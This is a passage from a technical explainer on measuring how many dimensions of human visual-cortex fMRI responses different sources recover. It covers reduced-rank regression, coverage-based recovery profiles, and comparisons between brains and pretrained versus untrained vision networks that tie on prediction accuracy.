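The researchers then take the eighth group of images, find each image's position along both directions of a pair, and compute the covariance between the two sets of positions. If a pair reflects only noise, the expected covariance is zero and the estimate can be negative, whereas in ordinary PCA noise always adds to the variance. To count as signal, a pattern must recur both when the images are shown again and when the images change.

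Beyond the first few pairs, each estimate is too noisy to interpret alone, so Gauthaman and colleagues average the estimates over ranges of ranks. The ranges widen as rank increases, with about three for every tenfold increase in rank. To find out what chance would produce, they shuffle the images in one set of test responses 5,000 times.

Each person had seen about 10,000 images, and the main analysis covered all visually responsive cortex, between 12,000 and 18,000 voxels per person. Gauthaman and colleagues detected signal over nearly four orders of magnitude of rank, or thousands of dimensions. The covariance fell roughly as a power law, in proportion to rank^−1.6, so the 10th dimension would have 2.5% as much covariance as the first, and the 100th would have 0.06%. Separate analyses of V1, V2, V3 and V4 gave similar curves over about three orders of magnitude.

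A frontal region that responds only weakly to images also gave a curve of similar shape, at about a tenth of the height. Gauthaman and colleagues think this suggests that the pattern extends beyond visual cortex. It also means that we can learn little about vision from the curve's shape alone. The researchers accept that other slowly declining curves, such as a lognormal, might fit as well as a power law. The argument for many dimensions doesn't depend on the exact curve, because the shuffled data rule out chance over most of the range.

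The same method can compare two people if X₁ contains one person's responses and X₂ contains the other's. U and V then rotate the two response spaces so that matching dimensions line up. Gauthaman and colleagues took this step from hyperalignment, a technique that matches people by their responses to the same images or films instead of by voxel location. A related technique, the shared response model, learns a common space with fewer dimensions than there are voxels.

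When Gauthaman and colleagues aligned two brains by anatomy, fitting both to a standard template and applying one person's directions to the other, they detected shared signal in only about ten dimensions. With the rotations, they detected it over slightly more than two orders of magnitude, using the 766 images that everyone had seen at least twice. The leading dimensions are broad patterns across the cortex that fall in roughly the same place in everyone. Later dimensions are finer, and their layout differs from person to person.

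To measure how much two people share at each rank k, Gauthaman and colleagues divide the covariance between the people by the covariance within each of them:

rₖ = Cₖ(X, Y) / √(Cₖ(X, X) × Cₖ(Y, Y))

If the covariance between two people is 0.6 and the covariances within them are 0.8 and 0.7, then rₖ is 0.80. The actual values of rₖ were high over many ranks, though signal specific to one person gradually appeared as the rank increased.

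Nakamura and colleagues describe every dimension in the target's own response space rather than in a common space. This suits their purpose because a common space is built from what people share, which makes it a poor place to look for dimensions that only the target has.

### How far the two results conflict

Both studies are compatible with a few dimensions dominating, so they conflict less than they appear to. If the signal followed the power law exactly over 10,000 dimensions, the first three would carry about 66% of the variance and the first ten about 82%. The dispute is about the remaining fifth or so of the signal, which Gauthaman and colleagues find spread thinly over thousands of dimensions and which gets almost no weight in the target reference.

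Nakamura and colleagues had far fewer images. Each of their references is based on 103 images, which allows at most 102 dimensions once the mean response is subtracted. When Gauthaman and colleagues reduced one person's data from 10,000 images to 766, they could no longer detect the signal at high ranks. But 766 images were still enough to find more than a hundred dimensions shared between people. Gauthaman and colleagues didn't test as few as 103 images, so it's hard to say how much of the fall from over a hundred dimensions to about five is due to the number of images.

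The limit of 20 on each fit's rank probably matters much less. The median selected rank was 3.33, so most fits stopped well below the limit.

The preference for the smallest adequate rank is a more likely cause. Suppose the best cross-validated correlation is 0.250, at rank 9, with a standard error of 0.020. If rank 3 scores 0.235, the rule selects rank 3 and excludes from the projector six dimensions that improved the prediction. Cross-validation on 103 images leaves only about 20 images for each check, so the standard errors are likely to be large and the rule will often discard dimensions. The rule is a sensible way to keep noise out, but it biases the count of dimensions downwards.

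The weights make this bias stronger, because a dimension gets weight only if repeated fits find the same direction. Gauthaman and colleagues use a weaker criterion, since they average over many dimensions. Suppose 500 dimensions each have a true covariance of 0.01, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. None could be detected individually, but their average has a standard error of about 0.0045, so it would be more than two standard errors above zero. Averaging can therefore show that there is signal somewhere among ranks 500 to 1,000 without identifying any direction that carries it.

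The two groups also started from different versions of the data. Nakamura and colleagues used responses processed with GLMdenoise, a program that estimates noise patterns from the recordings and removes them. Many researchers prefer the denoised version that the dataset provides, and *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) used it because it has the highest signal-to-noise ratio. Gauthaman and colleagues avoided it because denoising may remove faint but reliable signal, and because its settings were tuned to make repeated showings agree, which could bias any analysis of how well they agree. The second concern also applies to the target reference, which measures agreement between showings.

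Existing data could be used to test whether the low number of dimensions is a product of the study design. The comparison with other brains needs images that everyone saw, but the target reference needs only the target's own repeats. Researchers could therefore build it from the thousands of images that each person saw three times, using the less processed responses and the best-scoring rank. If the number of dimensions rose steadily with the number of images, the design would explain the low figure. If it levelled off at five or ten, that result would need to be reconciled with Gauthaman and colleagues' findings.

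Until someone does this, the target reference is most safely read as a list of the dimensions that can be identified individually from 103 images, each shown three times. The list is useful for comparing sources, because a dimension has to be identified before anyone can check whether a network recovers it, but it is weak evidence that the cortex is low-dimensional.

It also means that a network could recover every dimension in the reference and still miss a lot of faint signal. The usual scores wouldn't reveal this loss. When Gauthaman and colleagues reduced one person's data to its first ten principal components, its RSA score with another person's data hardly changed. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, similarly found that networks reduced to fewer than ten dimensions keep nearly the same representational similarity to the brain. That result may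 be due as much to the measure's insensitivity to the remaining dimensions as to the networks themselves.

### Dimensions that may belong to one person

A target reference comes from one person's brain, so it can include dimensions that other people lack. Gauthaman and colleagues left open whether the person-specific signal they saw at higher ranks reflects real differences in how people process images.

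In *High-dimensional spectrum of reliable individual differences in visual cortex*, Han and Bonner (2024) studied that question using films. They applied cross-decomposition to every pair among 40 people who had watched about 36 minutes of film. For each pair, they added up the correlations over a range of dimensions, such as the 11th to the 100th, and entered the total in one cell of a table. They made one such table from each half of the test data. If the same pairs are similar in both tables, the differences between people are reliable. The tables agreed well above chance across multiple orders of magnitude of dimension rank.

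In a larger analysis, *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience*, Han and Bonner (2025) tested whether the differences between people carry over to new material. Using data from 43 people and four films, they learned the dimensions shared by each pair of people from three films and tested them on the fourth. The differences remained reliable beyond a hundred dimensions in every region tested, including early visual cortex. Most of this held up when they controlled for how similar people's responses were voxel by voxel. Who resembled whom also varied across ranges of dimensions, which would be surprising if a single general factor were responsible.

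Some of these differences were related to what people remembered. After each film, the participants described it, and a language program turned the descriptions into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. Pairs of participants with more similar brain responses tended to give more similar descriptions, even when Han and Bonner used only dimensions 11 to 100. With the voxel-by-voxel control, that link disappeared in early visual cortex but remained in the later visual regions and in parietal and cingulate cortex. This is some evidence that the faint dimensions matter for what people remember about a film, though the evidence is weakest for the early regions, which make up most of the targets that Nakamura and colleagues study.

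Data quality is a possible confound. Someone who moves a lot in the scanner will look less similar to everyone else in every film, so motion also produces a reliable difference. The formula in the 2024 version does not correct for this. Noisy data also lower the voxel-by-voxel measure, so controlling for it should remove part of the effect, but perhaps not all.

These studies also don't show that anyone has a private dimension, meaning one that exists only in their own brain. Cross-decomposition between two people finds only dimensions that both have and measures how strongly they share them, so a private dimension wouldn't appear in the tables. To find one, a researcher would have to show that the dimension is reproducible across a person's own repeats and that it consistently can't be predicted from other people's brains. A single failure to predict it wouldn't be enough, because the other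 person's scans might be too noisy.

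## Measuring which dimensions a source recovers

The target reference gives every source the same list of dimensions to recover. To find which ones a source recovers, Nakamura and colleagues fit a regression from the source to the target and work out which response patterns the regression can predict. They then measure how much of each reference dimension lies within those patterns.

### Why ordinary ridge regression is not enough

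It might seem that we could fit an ordinary ridge regression and look at the patterns in its predictions. A result from Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, rules this out. They rearrange the ridge formula to show that the prediction for any new image is

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ

where y₁ to yₙ are the measured responses to the n training images, and m₁ to mₙ are numbers that depend on the source. Every prediction is therefore a mixture of the training responses, whatever the source is. Otsuka and colleagues were predicting image features from brain activity, but the algebra is the same in the other direction.

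With 309 training images, these mixtures span at most 308 dimensions once the mean is subtracted. Any source with enough independent features can produce all of them. ResNet-18's 960 features are enough, as are 960 columns of random numbers. The random numbers would predict very badly, but their predictions could form the same set of patterns. In the smallest target, which has 307 vertices, that set would normally be the whole response space, so every such source would seem to recover every dimension.

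### Limiting the rank

Nakamura and colleagues predict the target's responses from the source's activations or vertex responses using reduced-rank regression, the same rank-limited ridge regression they use to build the target reference. Each fit can use only k patterns over the target's vertices, so different sources can end up with different patterns.

*Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) describes how to compute the solution. The researcher first fits a ridge regression with no limit on rank, then finds the k patterns along which its predictions vary most, with a small adjustment for the penalty, and discards the part of the predictions that lies outside those patterns.

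Simplifying the weight matrix directly, instead of the predictions, can keep the wrong dimension. Suppose one dimension of the source has a weight of 2 and a variance of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a variance of 9. Each dimension contributes its squared weight times its variance to the predicted variance, so the first contributes 4 and the second contributes 9. Reduced-rank regression with k = 1 keeps the second dimension, while simplifying the weight matrix keeps the first because its weight is larger.

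Nakamura and colleagues choose k and the penalty α by five-fold cross-validation within the training images. They try the same ranks and penalties as for the target reference, and again take the smallest rank that scores within one standard error of the best. Wu and Pillow note that this rule gives more consistent ranks than taking the rank with the best score. Each check now has about 62 images instead of about 20, so the choice should be steadier.

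The selected rank also depends on how the regression handles noise. In recordings from primate V1 and V2, Wu and Pillow found that reduced-rank regression predicted best at rank 4 without a penalty, but kept improving up to rank 7 with one. We therefore shouldn't treat the selected rank as a count of the dimensions the source and target share.

For the networks that Nakamura and colleagues tested, the median selected rank was only 2.2. A stricter criterion can keep many more dimensions. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used the same kind of regression to predict brain activity during listening from language model activations. They required at least 99% of the maximum performance for both weakly and strongly predicted recording sites. In one of their three datasets, this took 20 dimensions on average. The data are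 too different to compare 2.2 with 20 directly, but a tolerance of one standard error can be much looser than one of 1% when the data are noisy.

### From predicted patterns to coverage

The k patterns define the source's predicted subspace. As in the target reference, Nakamura and colleagues describe the subspace by its projector

P = QQᵀ

where the columns of Q are any k axes of length 1, at right angles to each other, that span the subspace.

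Now take one dimension of the target reference, uⱼ, as an arrow of length 1. Its coverage is

cⱼ = ‖Qᵀuⱼ‖² = uⱼᵀPuⱼ

Coverage is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the predicted subspace. It is 1 if the arrow lies inside the subspace, 0.75 if the arrow is 30 degrees away from it, 0.5 at 45 degrees, and 0 at right angles.

To summarise the leading dimensions, Nakamura and colleagues average the coverages of the first k, using the reference weights w. (This k counts reference dimensions and has nothing to do with the rank of the fit.)

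Cₖ = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

The recovery profile is the curve of Cₖ as k goes from 1 to 10. Each point is the average coverage of the first k dimensions, so the curve drops whenever the next dimension has lower coverage than the average so far.

We can apply this to the earlier example, where source A predicted only dimension 1, and source B predicted two thirds of dimension 1 and all of dimension 2. Suppose the three dimensions, with signal variances of 6, 2 and 2, are also those of the target reference, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.4. A third source, C, predicts two thirds of dimension 1 and all of dimension 3. All three sources explain 60% of the signal.

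| Source | Dimensions covered | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| C | 1 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

At k = 3, the weights add up to 2.2. Source A covers 1/2.2 = 0.45 of that total, source B covers 1.8/2.2 = 0.82, and source C covers 1.4/2.2 = 0.64. B and C have the same accuracy and rank, and dimensions 2 and 3 carry equal signal variance. B has higher coverage because the repeated fits found dimension 2 more consistently, which gave it a larger weight.

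The last column is the profile mean, a one-number summary that Nakamura and colleagues compute over ten points:

profile mean = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₁₀) / 10

The first dimension is included in all ten points and the tenth in only one, so the profile mean favours the leading dimensions through this repetition as well as through their weights.

To put a network's profile mean on a human scale, Nakamura and colleagues divide it by the median for the seven other people who serve as sources for the same target:

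brain-referenced score = source's profile mean / median profile mean of the other brains

If the median brain behaved like source B, source A would score 0.67/0.94 = 0.71 and source C would score 0.78. A score of 1 means the source covers as much of the reference as a typical other person does. A network can score above 1 without being more brain-like than a human brain, because the score concerns only the part of the network that the regression used. The score also isn't corrected for noise in the human sources, so noisier scans will tend to lower the median and raise every network's score.

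Two sources can have the same profile mean but differently shaped curves. As a supplementary check, Nakamura and colleagues divide each curve by its own mean and calculate its shape distance, the root-mean-square difference from the median brain's curve. A network whose coverage was 20% below the brain's at every point would have a shape distance of zero. With source B as the median brain, source A has a shape distance of 0.30, because its curve starts at the same height as B's and then falls below it.

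### Coverage is not accuracy along a dimension

Source B gets full credit for dimension 1 although it predicts only two thirds of the variance there. Coverage depends on whether a pattern is available to the predictions, regardless of how much of the pattern's variation they get right. A source that predicted 5.9 units of variance along dimension 1 and 0.1 along dimension 2 would have the same coverage as source B.

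Wu and Pillow recommend a different statistic, the participation ratio, for describing how evenly a prediction uses its dimensions. It equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the predicted variance along one dimension. The ratio is 1.8 for source B, which has variances of 4 and 2, and 1.03 for the lopsided source, where the second dimension barely counts. In practice, cross-validation would probably remove a dimension that contributed so little, so the most extreme cases would not distort coverage.

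Conversely, a source may predict a lot of variance outside the first ten reference dimensions, which raises its accuracy without raising its profile.

Nakamura and colleagues checked how closely coverage and prediction agree. They projected the predicted and measured responses to the test images onto each reference dimension and correlated the two projections across images. They then compared these correlations with coverage for thousands of combinations of source and dimension.

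| Source | Correlation between coverage and held-out prediction |
|---|---|
| Other people's brains | 0.83 |
| Pretrained networks | 0.73 |
| Untrained networks | 0.63 |

A source usually predicts the dimensions it covers better than those it doesn't, but the relationship between coverage and prediction is weaker for networks. Based on the squared correlations, coverage accounts for about 69% of the variation in held-out prediction for brains and only 40% for untrained networks, so coverage is weaker evidence that an untrained network predicts a dimension well.

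Some of the agreement may also arise because the leading dimensions are the most reproducible, which makes them easier both to cover and to predict. This alone would produce a positive correlation. A stricter check would compare sources on one dimension at a time, for instance by testing whether the networks that best cover a target's second dimension also predict it best.

### Why accuracy comes from a separate readout

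Nakamura and colleagues use separate fits to define the predicted subspace and to measure accuracy. After finding a source's k useful dimensions, they compute each image's position along them. They then fit a second ridge regression, the readout, from these positions to the target's full response. They choose the readout's penalty by separate cross-validation and calculate the accuracy score from its predictions for the test images.

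The two regressions use different penalties because their risks of overfitting differ. The first has to find a few useful dimensions among hundreds or thousands of features with only 309 images, so it needs a heavy penalty to avoid fitting noise. The second, the readout, starts from only two or three numbers per image, so it has little risk of overfitting. A heavy penalty there would shrink the contribution of the weaker dimensions and could lower the accuracy.

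The selected values fit this explanation. Over 10,640 fits, the median penalty was 1,000 for finding the subspace and 10⁻⁶, the smallest value available, for the readout. The two penalties were equal in only 0.4% of fits and were almost uncorrelated (0.044 on a log scale). Paris and Finn also refit a ridge regression after reducing the language model's activations to a given rank.

The readout's penalty changes how much each pattern contributes to a prediction, but the predictions are still mixtures of the same k patterns. Tuning the readout can therefore improve a source's accuracy without improving its coverage. The accuracy score reflects everything the source misses, because it compares the predictions with the full measured response, including the part outside the predicted subspace.

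### How rank limits coverage

A source's coverage, summed over every dimension of the response space, equals the rank of its fit. A rank-2 source therefore has a total coverage of 2 across about 600 dimensions. It can cover two dimensions fully or four by half, but it can't fully cover three.

In the example, source A has rank 1 and source B has rank 2, and each covers as much of the reference as its rank allows, so their profiles differ only because B has one more dimension. B and C have the same rank but cover different dimensions, which fully explains the difference between their profiles. In real comparisons, sources can differ in both rank and the dimensions they cover, so Nakamura and colleagues also compared sources at fixed ranks.

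Reference weights can't exceed 1, and in the real data they add up to about 3.33 for a typical target. A rank-2 source can therefore cover at most 2/3.33, or 60%, of the total weight. A network with a median rank of 2.2 will often fall short of the full reference, whatever its features contain.

Low coverage is also weak evidence that the source lacks a dimension. Cross-validation may have dropped a dimension that the source could predict, but too weakly to detect with 309 images. This must happen when one person's responses are used to predict another's, because Gauthaman and colleagues found that pairs of people in the same dataset share over a hundred dimensions, far more than any of these fits can keep. High coverage is better evidence that the source has a dimension, because cross-validation keeps a dimension only if it improves prediction.

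### What other people's brains recover

When Nakamura and colleagues used other people's brain responses as sources, average coverage was 0.959 for the leading dimension and 0.868 over the first ten. Almost anyone's brain responses can therefore recover the most reproducible dimension of almost anyone else's early visual responses.

The fall is modest partly because the average still includes the leading dimension. In a typical target, that dimension can carry at most about 31% of the weight in the first ten, which leaves a weighted coverage of roughly 0.83 for the other nine. Most of the weight among those nine belongs to the second, third and fourth dimensions, so we can infer little about the tenth from this figure.

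We also can't attribute the whole fall to differences between people. A rank-3 source could cover at most the three largest weights, which hold 88.6% of the total on average, or about 91% of the weight in the first ten. The human result of 0.868 is not far below that limit and is higher than a rank-2 source could reach in a typical target, so the regressions between people probably kept about three dimensions, compared with two for the networks. Noise in the source person's scans may also have reduced coverage.

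The human profile helps us interpret a network's failures better than a single human score can. Suppose a network recovers the leading dimension well, but its curve then drops. If the curves for other brains drop at the same point, the missing dimensions may be peculiar to the target person or too noisy for any source to recover. If the other brains' curves stay high, the network is missing dimensions that people share. Two networks with equal accuracy could differ in whether they miss these shared dimensions.

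The profile also contains information that the accuracy score doesn't. Nakamura and colleagues found that the accuracy of prediction between brains was related to the profile's overall height but didn't determine its shape.

### Why the dimensions should stay unnamed

Individual dimensions can be unstable even when the subspace they span is stable, which makes it risky to name, say, the second dimension of someone's V1 from the photographs at its two ends. Suppose two dimensions have reference weights of 0.80 and 0.70, and noise adds 0.05 to the entry of the reference matrix that links them. Both dimensions then turn by 22.5 degrees within their shared plane. A source that covered only the original first dimension now covers 85% of the new first dimension and 15% of the new second one, although the source has not changed. A source that covered the whole plane still covers both fully.

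If the weights had been 0.80 and 0.20, the same noise would have turned the dimensions by less than 5 degrees. In general, the Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a subspace can turn, based on the size of the disturbance divided by the gap between the eigenvalues inside the subspace and those outside it. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) adapts the theorem for practical use. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses the theorem to justify comparing groups of leading eigenvectors instead of matching them one by one.

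This is why Nakamura and colleagues report weighted coverage over the first k dimensions and treat the coverage of single dimensions as a diagnostic. Grouping doesn't completely remove the problem. The first point of the profile is the coverage of one dimension, so it can move a lot if the first two weights are nearly equal. Later points can also move if the cut falls between two dimensions with similar weights. A difference that persists across values of k is therefore more reliable evidence than a difference at one value.

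Dimensions with the same number may represent different things in different people and regions. The human figure of 0.959 is an average over the leading dimensions of all 560 references, so it doesn't describe the recovery of any one kind of visual information. The profile can show that a network recovers less of the reference than other brains do, but finding out what the missing dimensions represent would take a separate study of the images that drive them.

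## Comparing sources that tie on accuracy

A recovery profile adds information to an accuracy score only if sources with the same accuracy can have different profiles. To test this, Nakamura and colleagues paired each of four networks with an untrained copy of itself and compared their profiles on the targets that the two versions predict about equally well.

### Networks, ties and ordinary human variation

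Three of the four networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. The number in each name is the network's depth in layers. The fourth network, ViT-B/16, is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and combines information between patches. The pretrained version of each network learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The untrained version has the same layers but random weights.

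Nakamura and colleagues take activations from the same layers of both versions of each network. This gives 960 features for ResNet-18, 1,472 for VGG-16, 3,072 for ViT-B/16 and 3,840 for ResNet-50. The two versions therefore have the same number of features and differ only in their weights.

Four architectures and 112 targets make 448 architecture-target pairs. Two sources tie if their accuracies on a target differ by no more than 0.01. This margin is narrow, since the pretrained networks beat their untrained copies by about 0.07 on average.

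People who tie on accuracy don't have identical profiles either, so the comparison needs a measure of ordinary human variation. The seven human sources for each target make 21 pairs. For the pairs that tie under the same rule, Nakamura and colleagues calculated the difference between the two people's profile means. They use 0.035 as the threshold because the difference is no larger than that in 90% of these tied pairs.

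Networks may exceed the threshold a little too easily, because two networks with profile means near 0.6 have more room to differ than two people do. The typical human source has a profile mean of about 0.90, close to the maximum of 1.

### The 29 ties

Only 29 of the 448 pairs tie. Accuracies within these pairs differ by 0.0024 on average, but the pretrained network's profile mean is higher by an average of 0.149 (95% interval about 0.10 to 0.20), more than four times the human threshold. The difference in profile means exceeds the threshold in 23 of the 29 pairs, compared with the about three we would expect if networks varied only as much as people do. The pretrained network has the higher profile mean in 21 of those 23 pairs and the untrained network in the other two, so training doesn't always widen coverage.

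The interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the targets. It shows how much the result depends on which targets were included, but it can't show how the result would change with other photographs or architectures. The bootstrap also treats the 14 targets from one person's brain as if they were independent.

The choice of 0.01 as the limit for a tie makes little difference:

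| Largest accuracy gap allowed | Pairs | Mean profile gap | 95% interval | Pairs where the pretrained network is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 17 | 0.133 | 0.070 to 0.196 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 29 | 0.149 | 0.103 to 0.200 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 60 | 0.140 | 0.111 to 0.173 | 92% |
| 0.03 | 94 | 0.144 | 0.118 to 0.171 | 91% |
| No limit | 448 | 0.214 | 0.198 to 0.229 | not given |

The profile gap stays near 0.14 as the limit tightens, whereas it should shrink towards zero if small leftover differences in accuracy were producing it. Accuracy does matter, because the gap is larger in the last row, where the pretrained network can also predict better. But about 70% of the overall gap remains among the ties.

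Nakamura and colleagues give the example of a target that the pretrained and untrained versions of VGG-16 predict almost equally well. The pretrained version has higher average coverage at every point of the profile, from the first dimension to the first ten. We should expect to find ties with VGG-16 because its untrained version is the most accurate of the four untrained networks, averaging 0.258 compared with 0.285 for the pretrained version. Yet untrained VGG-16 has the lowest profile mean of the four, 0.498.

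### How a tie can hide a difference in coverage

Across all pairs, and averaged over several sets of random weights, pretrained networks cover 0.137 more of the leading, most reproducible dimension than untrained networks do. When the gain is averaged over the first two dimensions, or over any larger number up to the first ten, it is between 0.178 and 0.189. The average for the first two includes the smaller gain on the leading dimension, so the gain on the second alone must be roughly 0.22 or more.

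An untrained network that covers less can still tie on accuracy by more accurately predicting the patterns it does cover, or by predicting parts of the response outside the first ten reference dimensions.

Coverage gives full credit even for poorly predicted patterns, so the pretrained network in a tied pair may have an extra dimension that it predicts only weakly. In that case, the two networks differ less than their profiles suggest. Nakamura and colleagues measured how well sources predict each dimension on new images, but they report one result each for human sources, pretrained networks and untrained networks, and none for the tied pairs. Comparing the two members of each tied pair one dimension at a time would show how well the pretrained network predicts the extra dimensions.

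### Trained networks are much closer to one another

Researchers rarely need brain data to tell a trained network from an untrained one. They more often want to choose between trained networks, and here the profile adds less. Nakamura and colleagues give average results for 19 trained and 6 untrained networks in an appendix, which they present as an illustration of the method rather than a definitive ranking. These are some of them:

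| Network | Accuracy | Profile mean | Brain-referenced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP So400m/14 | 0.320 | 0.835 | 0.929 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially robust | 0.312 | 0.811 | 0.902 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.296 | 0.776 | 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, trained with DINO | 0.295 | 0.765 | 0.852 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.295 | 0.727 | 0.809 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.293 | 0.770 | 0.857 |
| VGG-16 | 0.285 | 0.720 | 0.801 |
| DFN ViT-L/14 | 0.281 | 0.768 | 0.855 |
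| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.281 | 0.716 | 0.797 |
| VGG-16, untrained | 0.258 | 0.498 | 0.553 |
| ResNet-18, untrained | 0.239 | 0.551 | 0.612 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 0.226 | 0.582 | 0.647 |
| ViT-B/16, untrained | 0.174 | 0.512 | 0.570 |

Among the 19 trained networks, accuracy and profile mean largely rise together (correlation 0.87), with an extra 0.01 of accuracy going with about 0.02 of profile mean. SigLIP, which learned by matching images with text, scores highest on both measures. The adversarially robust ResNet-50, which learned to classify images correctly despite small changes designed to fool it, scores higher than the standard ResNet-50 on both. In these cases, comparing accuracy alone would have led to the same conclusion.

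Some trained networks tie on accuracy but differ in profile. ResNet-18 and the ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, both score 0.295, but their profile means are 0.727 and 0.765. Training without labels probably doesn't explain the difference, because the ordinary ResNet-50, which was trained with labels, has almost the same results as the DINO version. The two ResNet-50s share an architecture and have four times as many features as ResNet-18, so architecture or size is a more likely cause.

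Sixty-three pairs of trained networks have average accuracies within 0.01 of each other. Their profile means differ by 0.022 on average and by 0.055 at most, far less than the average gap of 0.149 between tied pretrained and untrained networks. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because averaging accuracy over 112 targets can hide larger differences in single targets. A proper test would match trained networks target by target, as Nakamura and colleagues did for the pretrained and untrained versions.

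The largest separation is between trained and untrained networks. The lowest profile mean among the trained networks is 0.716 and the highest among the untrained ones is 0.582. Average accuracy also separates them, but narrowly, with a lowest trained score of 0.273 and a highest untrained score of 0.258.

The networks group differently by the shape of their profiles. Untrained ViT-B/16 covers the leading dimension much better than the later ones, so its curve drops steeply, and its shape distance from the typical human curve is 0.204. The distance is only 0.090 to 0.095 for the untrained ResNets and VGG-16, close to the trained ConvNeXt-Tiny's 0.086. These untrained networks recover less than trained ones, but their coverage falls off in a similar way.

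Comparisons among networks, without brain data, also separate trained networks from untrained ones. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the similarities that 162 vision models find between 22,248 object images into 50 dimensions per model. Some dimensions recurred in many trained models, while others were specific to one. Untrained networks scored near the bottom on this measure of recurrence, about as low as random noise or raw pixels. Training therefore seems to give very different networks some dimensions in common, which may be why trained networks have such similar profiles. This evidence is indirect because Mahner and colleagues mainly analysed each network's second-to-last layer, which matches late visual regions better than V1.

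Trained networks may still differ in ways that a profile misses. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, which shares three authors with the main study, tests this with metamers, which here are images that look different from a photograph but leave a model's predicted brain responses almost unchanged. The researchers grouped their 80 pretrained networks into 15 architecture families, made metamers for each family, and checked whether the other families' predictions also stayed the same. A score of 0 means no change in the predicted responses, and −1 means as large a change as between two different photographs, on average. The mean score was −0.087 within the family each metamer was made for and −0.413 for other families.

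The advantage within families is expected, since the researchers optimised the images to produce it. The −0.413 is more informative because it means an image change that hardly affects one family's predictions can substantially alter another's, even though both learned to predict the same brain. But the metamers started as random pixels, and networks that disagree about such images might agree about ordinary photographs. The study also didn't match the families on accuracy, so it can't replace a comparison of trained networks that tie.

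### Ties between a network and a brain

None of these results directly tests a network that predicts as accurately as another person's brain. Nakamura and colleagues plot the accuracy of the human sources but don't give numbers for it. They say that tied pairs involving networks differ more in profile than tied pairs of people do, but they don't give a figure for pairs of one network and one person.

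The brain-referenced scores come closest to comparing sources at equal accuracy, but they don't hold accuracy fixed. Trained networks score from about 0.80 to 0.93, so even the best recovers somewhat less than the typical person. If the human sources also predict better, the networks' lower profiles may add no information beyond the accuracy scores.

Researchers could test this directly with the existing data by selecting pairs of one person and one network that tie on accuracy and comparing their profiles. With seven people and four pretrained networks per target, there are 3,136 person-network pairs to select from. Noise lowers a human source's raw accuracy, so a person who ties with a network probably shares more signal with the target than the network does, and should recover more of the reference. Selecting ties on noise-corrected accuracy would make the comparison fairer.

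### Are the tied pairs unusual?

The ties make up about 6% of the pairs and are unlikely to be typical. A pretrained network usually predicts better than its untrained copy, so the two tie only when the untrained network does unusually well or the pretrained one unusually badly. The ties are probably also spread unevenly across architectures. The average accuracy gap is 0.027 for VGG-16 but 0.119 for ViT-B/16, so most ties may come from VGG-16 and few from ViT-B/16.

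Ties could also occur where the brain data are so noisy that every source scores badly. If most of the 29 were like this, we would learn little from them about good models. To address this, Nakamura and colleagues separately check the quarter of network and target combinations with the highest accuracy. Brain-referenced scores still vary widely within that group and are still higher for pretrained networks than for untrained ones. The check doesn't match networks on accuracy, but it shows that the separation isn't confined to targets that networks predict badly.

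Chance also affects the accuracy scores. Some pairs will look tied only because the untrained network happened to score too high on these images or the pretrained one too low, so the true accuracy gap in the 29 pairs is probably larger than 0.0024. This is unlikely to explain the whole profile gap of 0.149, which would correspond to an accuracy gap of about 0.07 based on the trend among trained networks. Both networks in a pair also predict the same measured responses, so much of the noise affects them equally.

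The 29 ties show that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal coverage. They are a poor guide to how often researchers will encounter this problem, because few would choose between a trained network and a random one.

### Averaging over position can create ties

Nakamura and colleagues average each activation over all positions in the image, which discards location information that V1 to hV4 carry. This may lower one network's accuracy more than another's and so bring the two closer together.

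Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, measured this effect with the same 515 photographs and eight people. Leutenegger used ridge regression to predict V1 from the first block of layers in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and from the same block in an untrained copy. The trained network led by 0.017 when activations were averaged over the whole image, by 0.054 when they were averaged separately within each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, and by 0.070 with an 8 × 8 grid. It was ahead in all eight people in all three comparisons.

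For individual people, the lead was as small as 0.012 with full averaging, almost a tie by the 0.01 rule, but never below 0.058 with the 8 × 8 grid. Some of the 29 ties could therefore disappear if Nakamura and colleagues kept positions, though they use larger networks and several layers.

A finer grid also gives the regression more features, so the gain might not come from position. Leutenegger tested this on a second dataset, of photographs of single objects, by shuffling the grid cells differently for every image. This keeps the number of features the same but removes the information about their position. Both the trained and the untrained network predicted V1 less accurately after the shuffle in all three people, so position does contribute.

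Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development*, had the same problem with films. They first averaged the first-layer activations of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, over position, which left 64 numbers per frame. These explained little of the response in visual regions. When they instead kept all 46,656 activations and compressed them to 128 numbers, they predicted the responses substantially better. This version had twice as many features, so keeping the position information may not account for all of the improvement.

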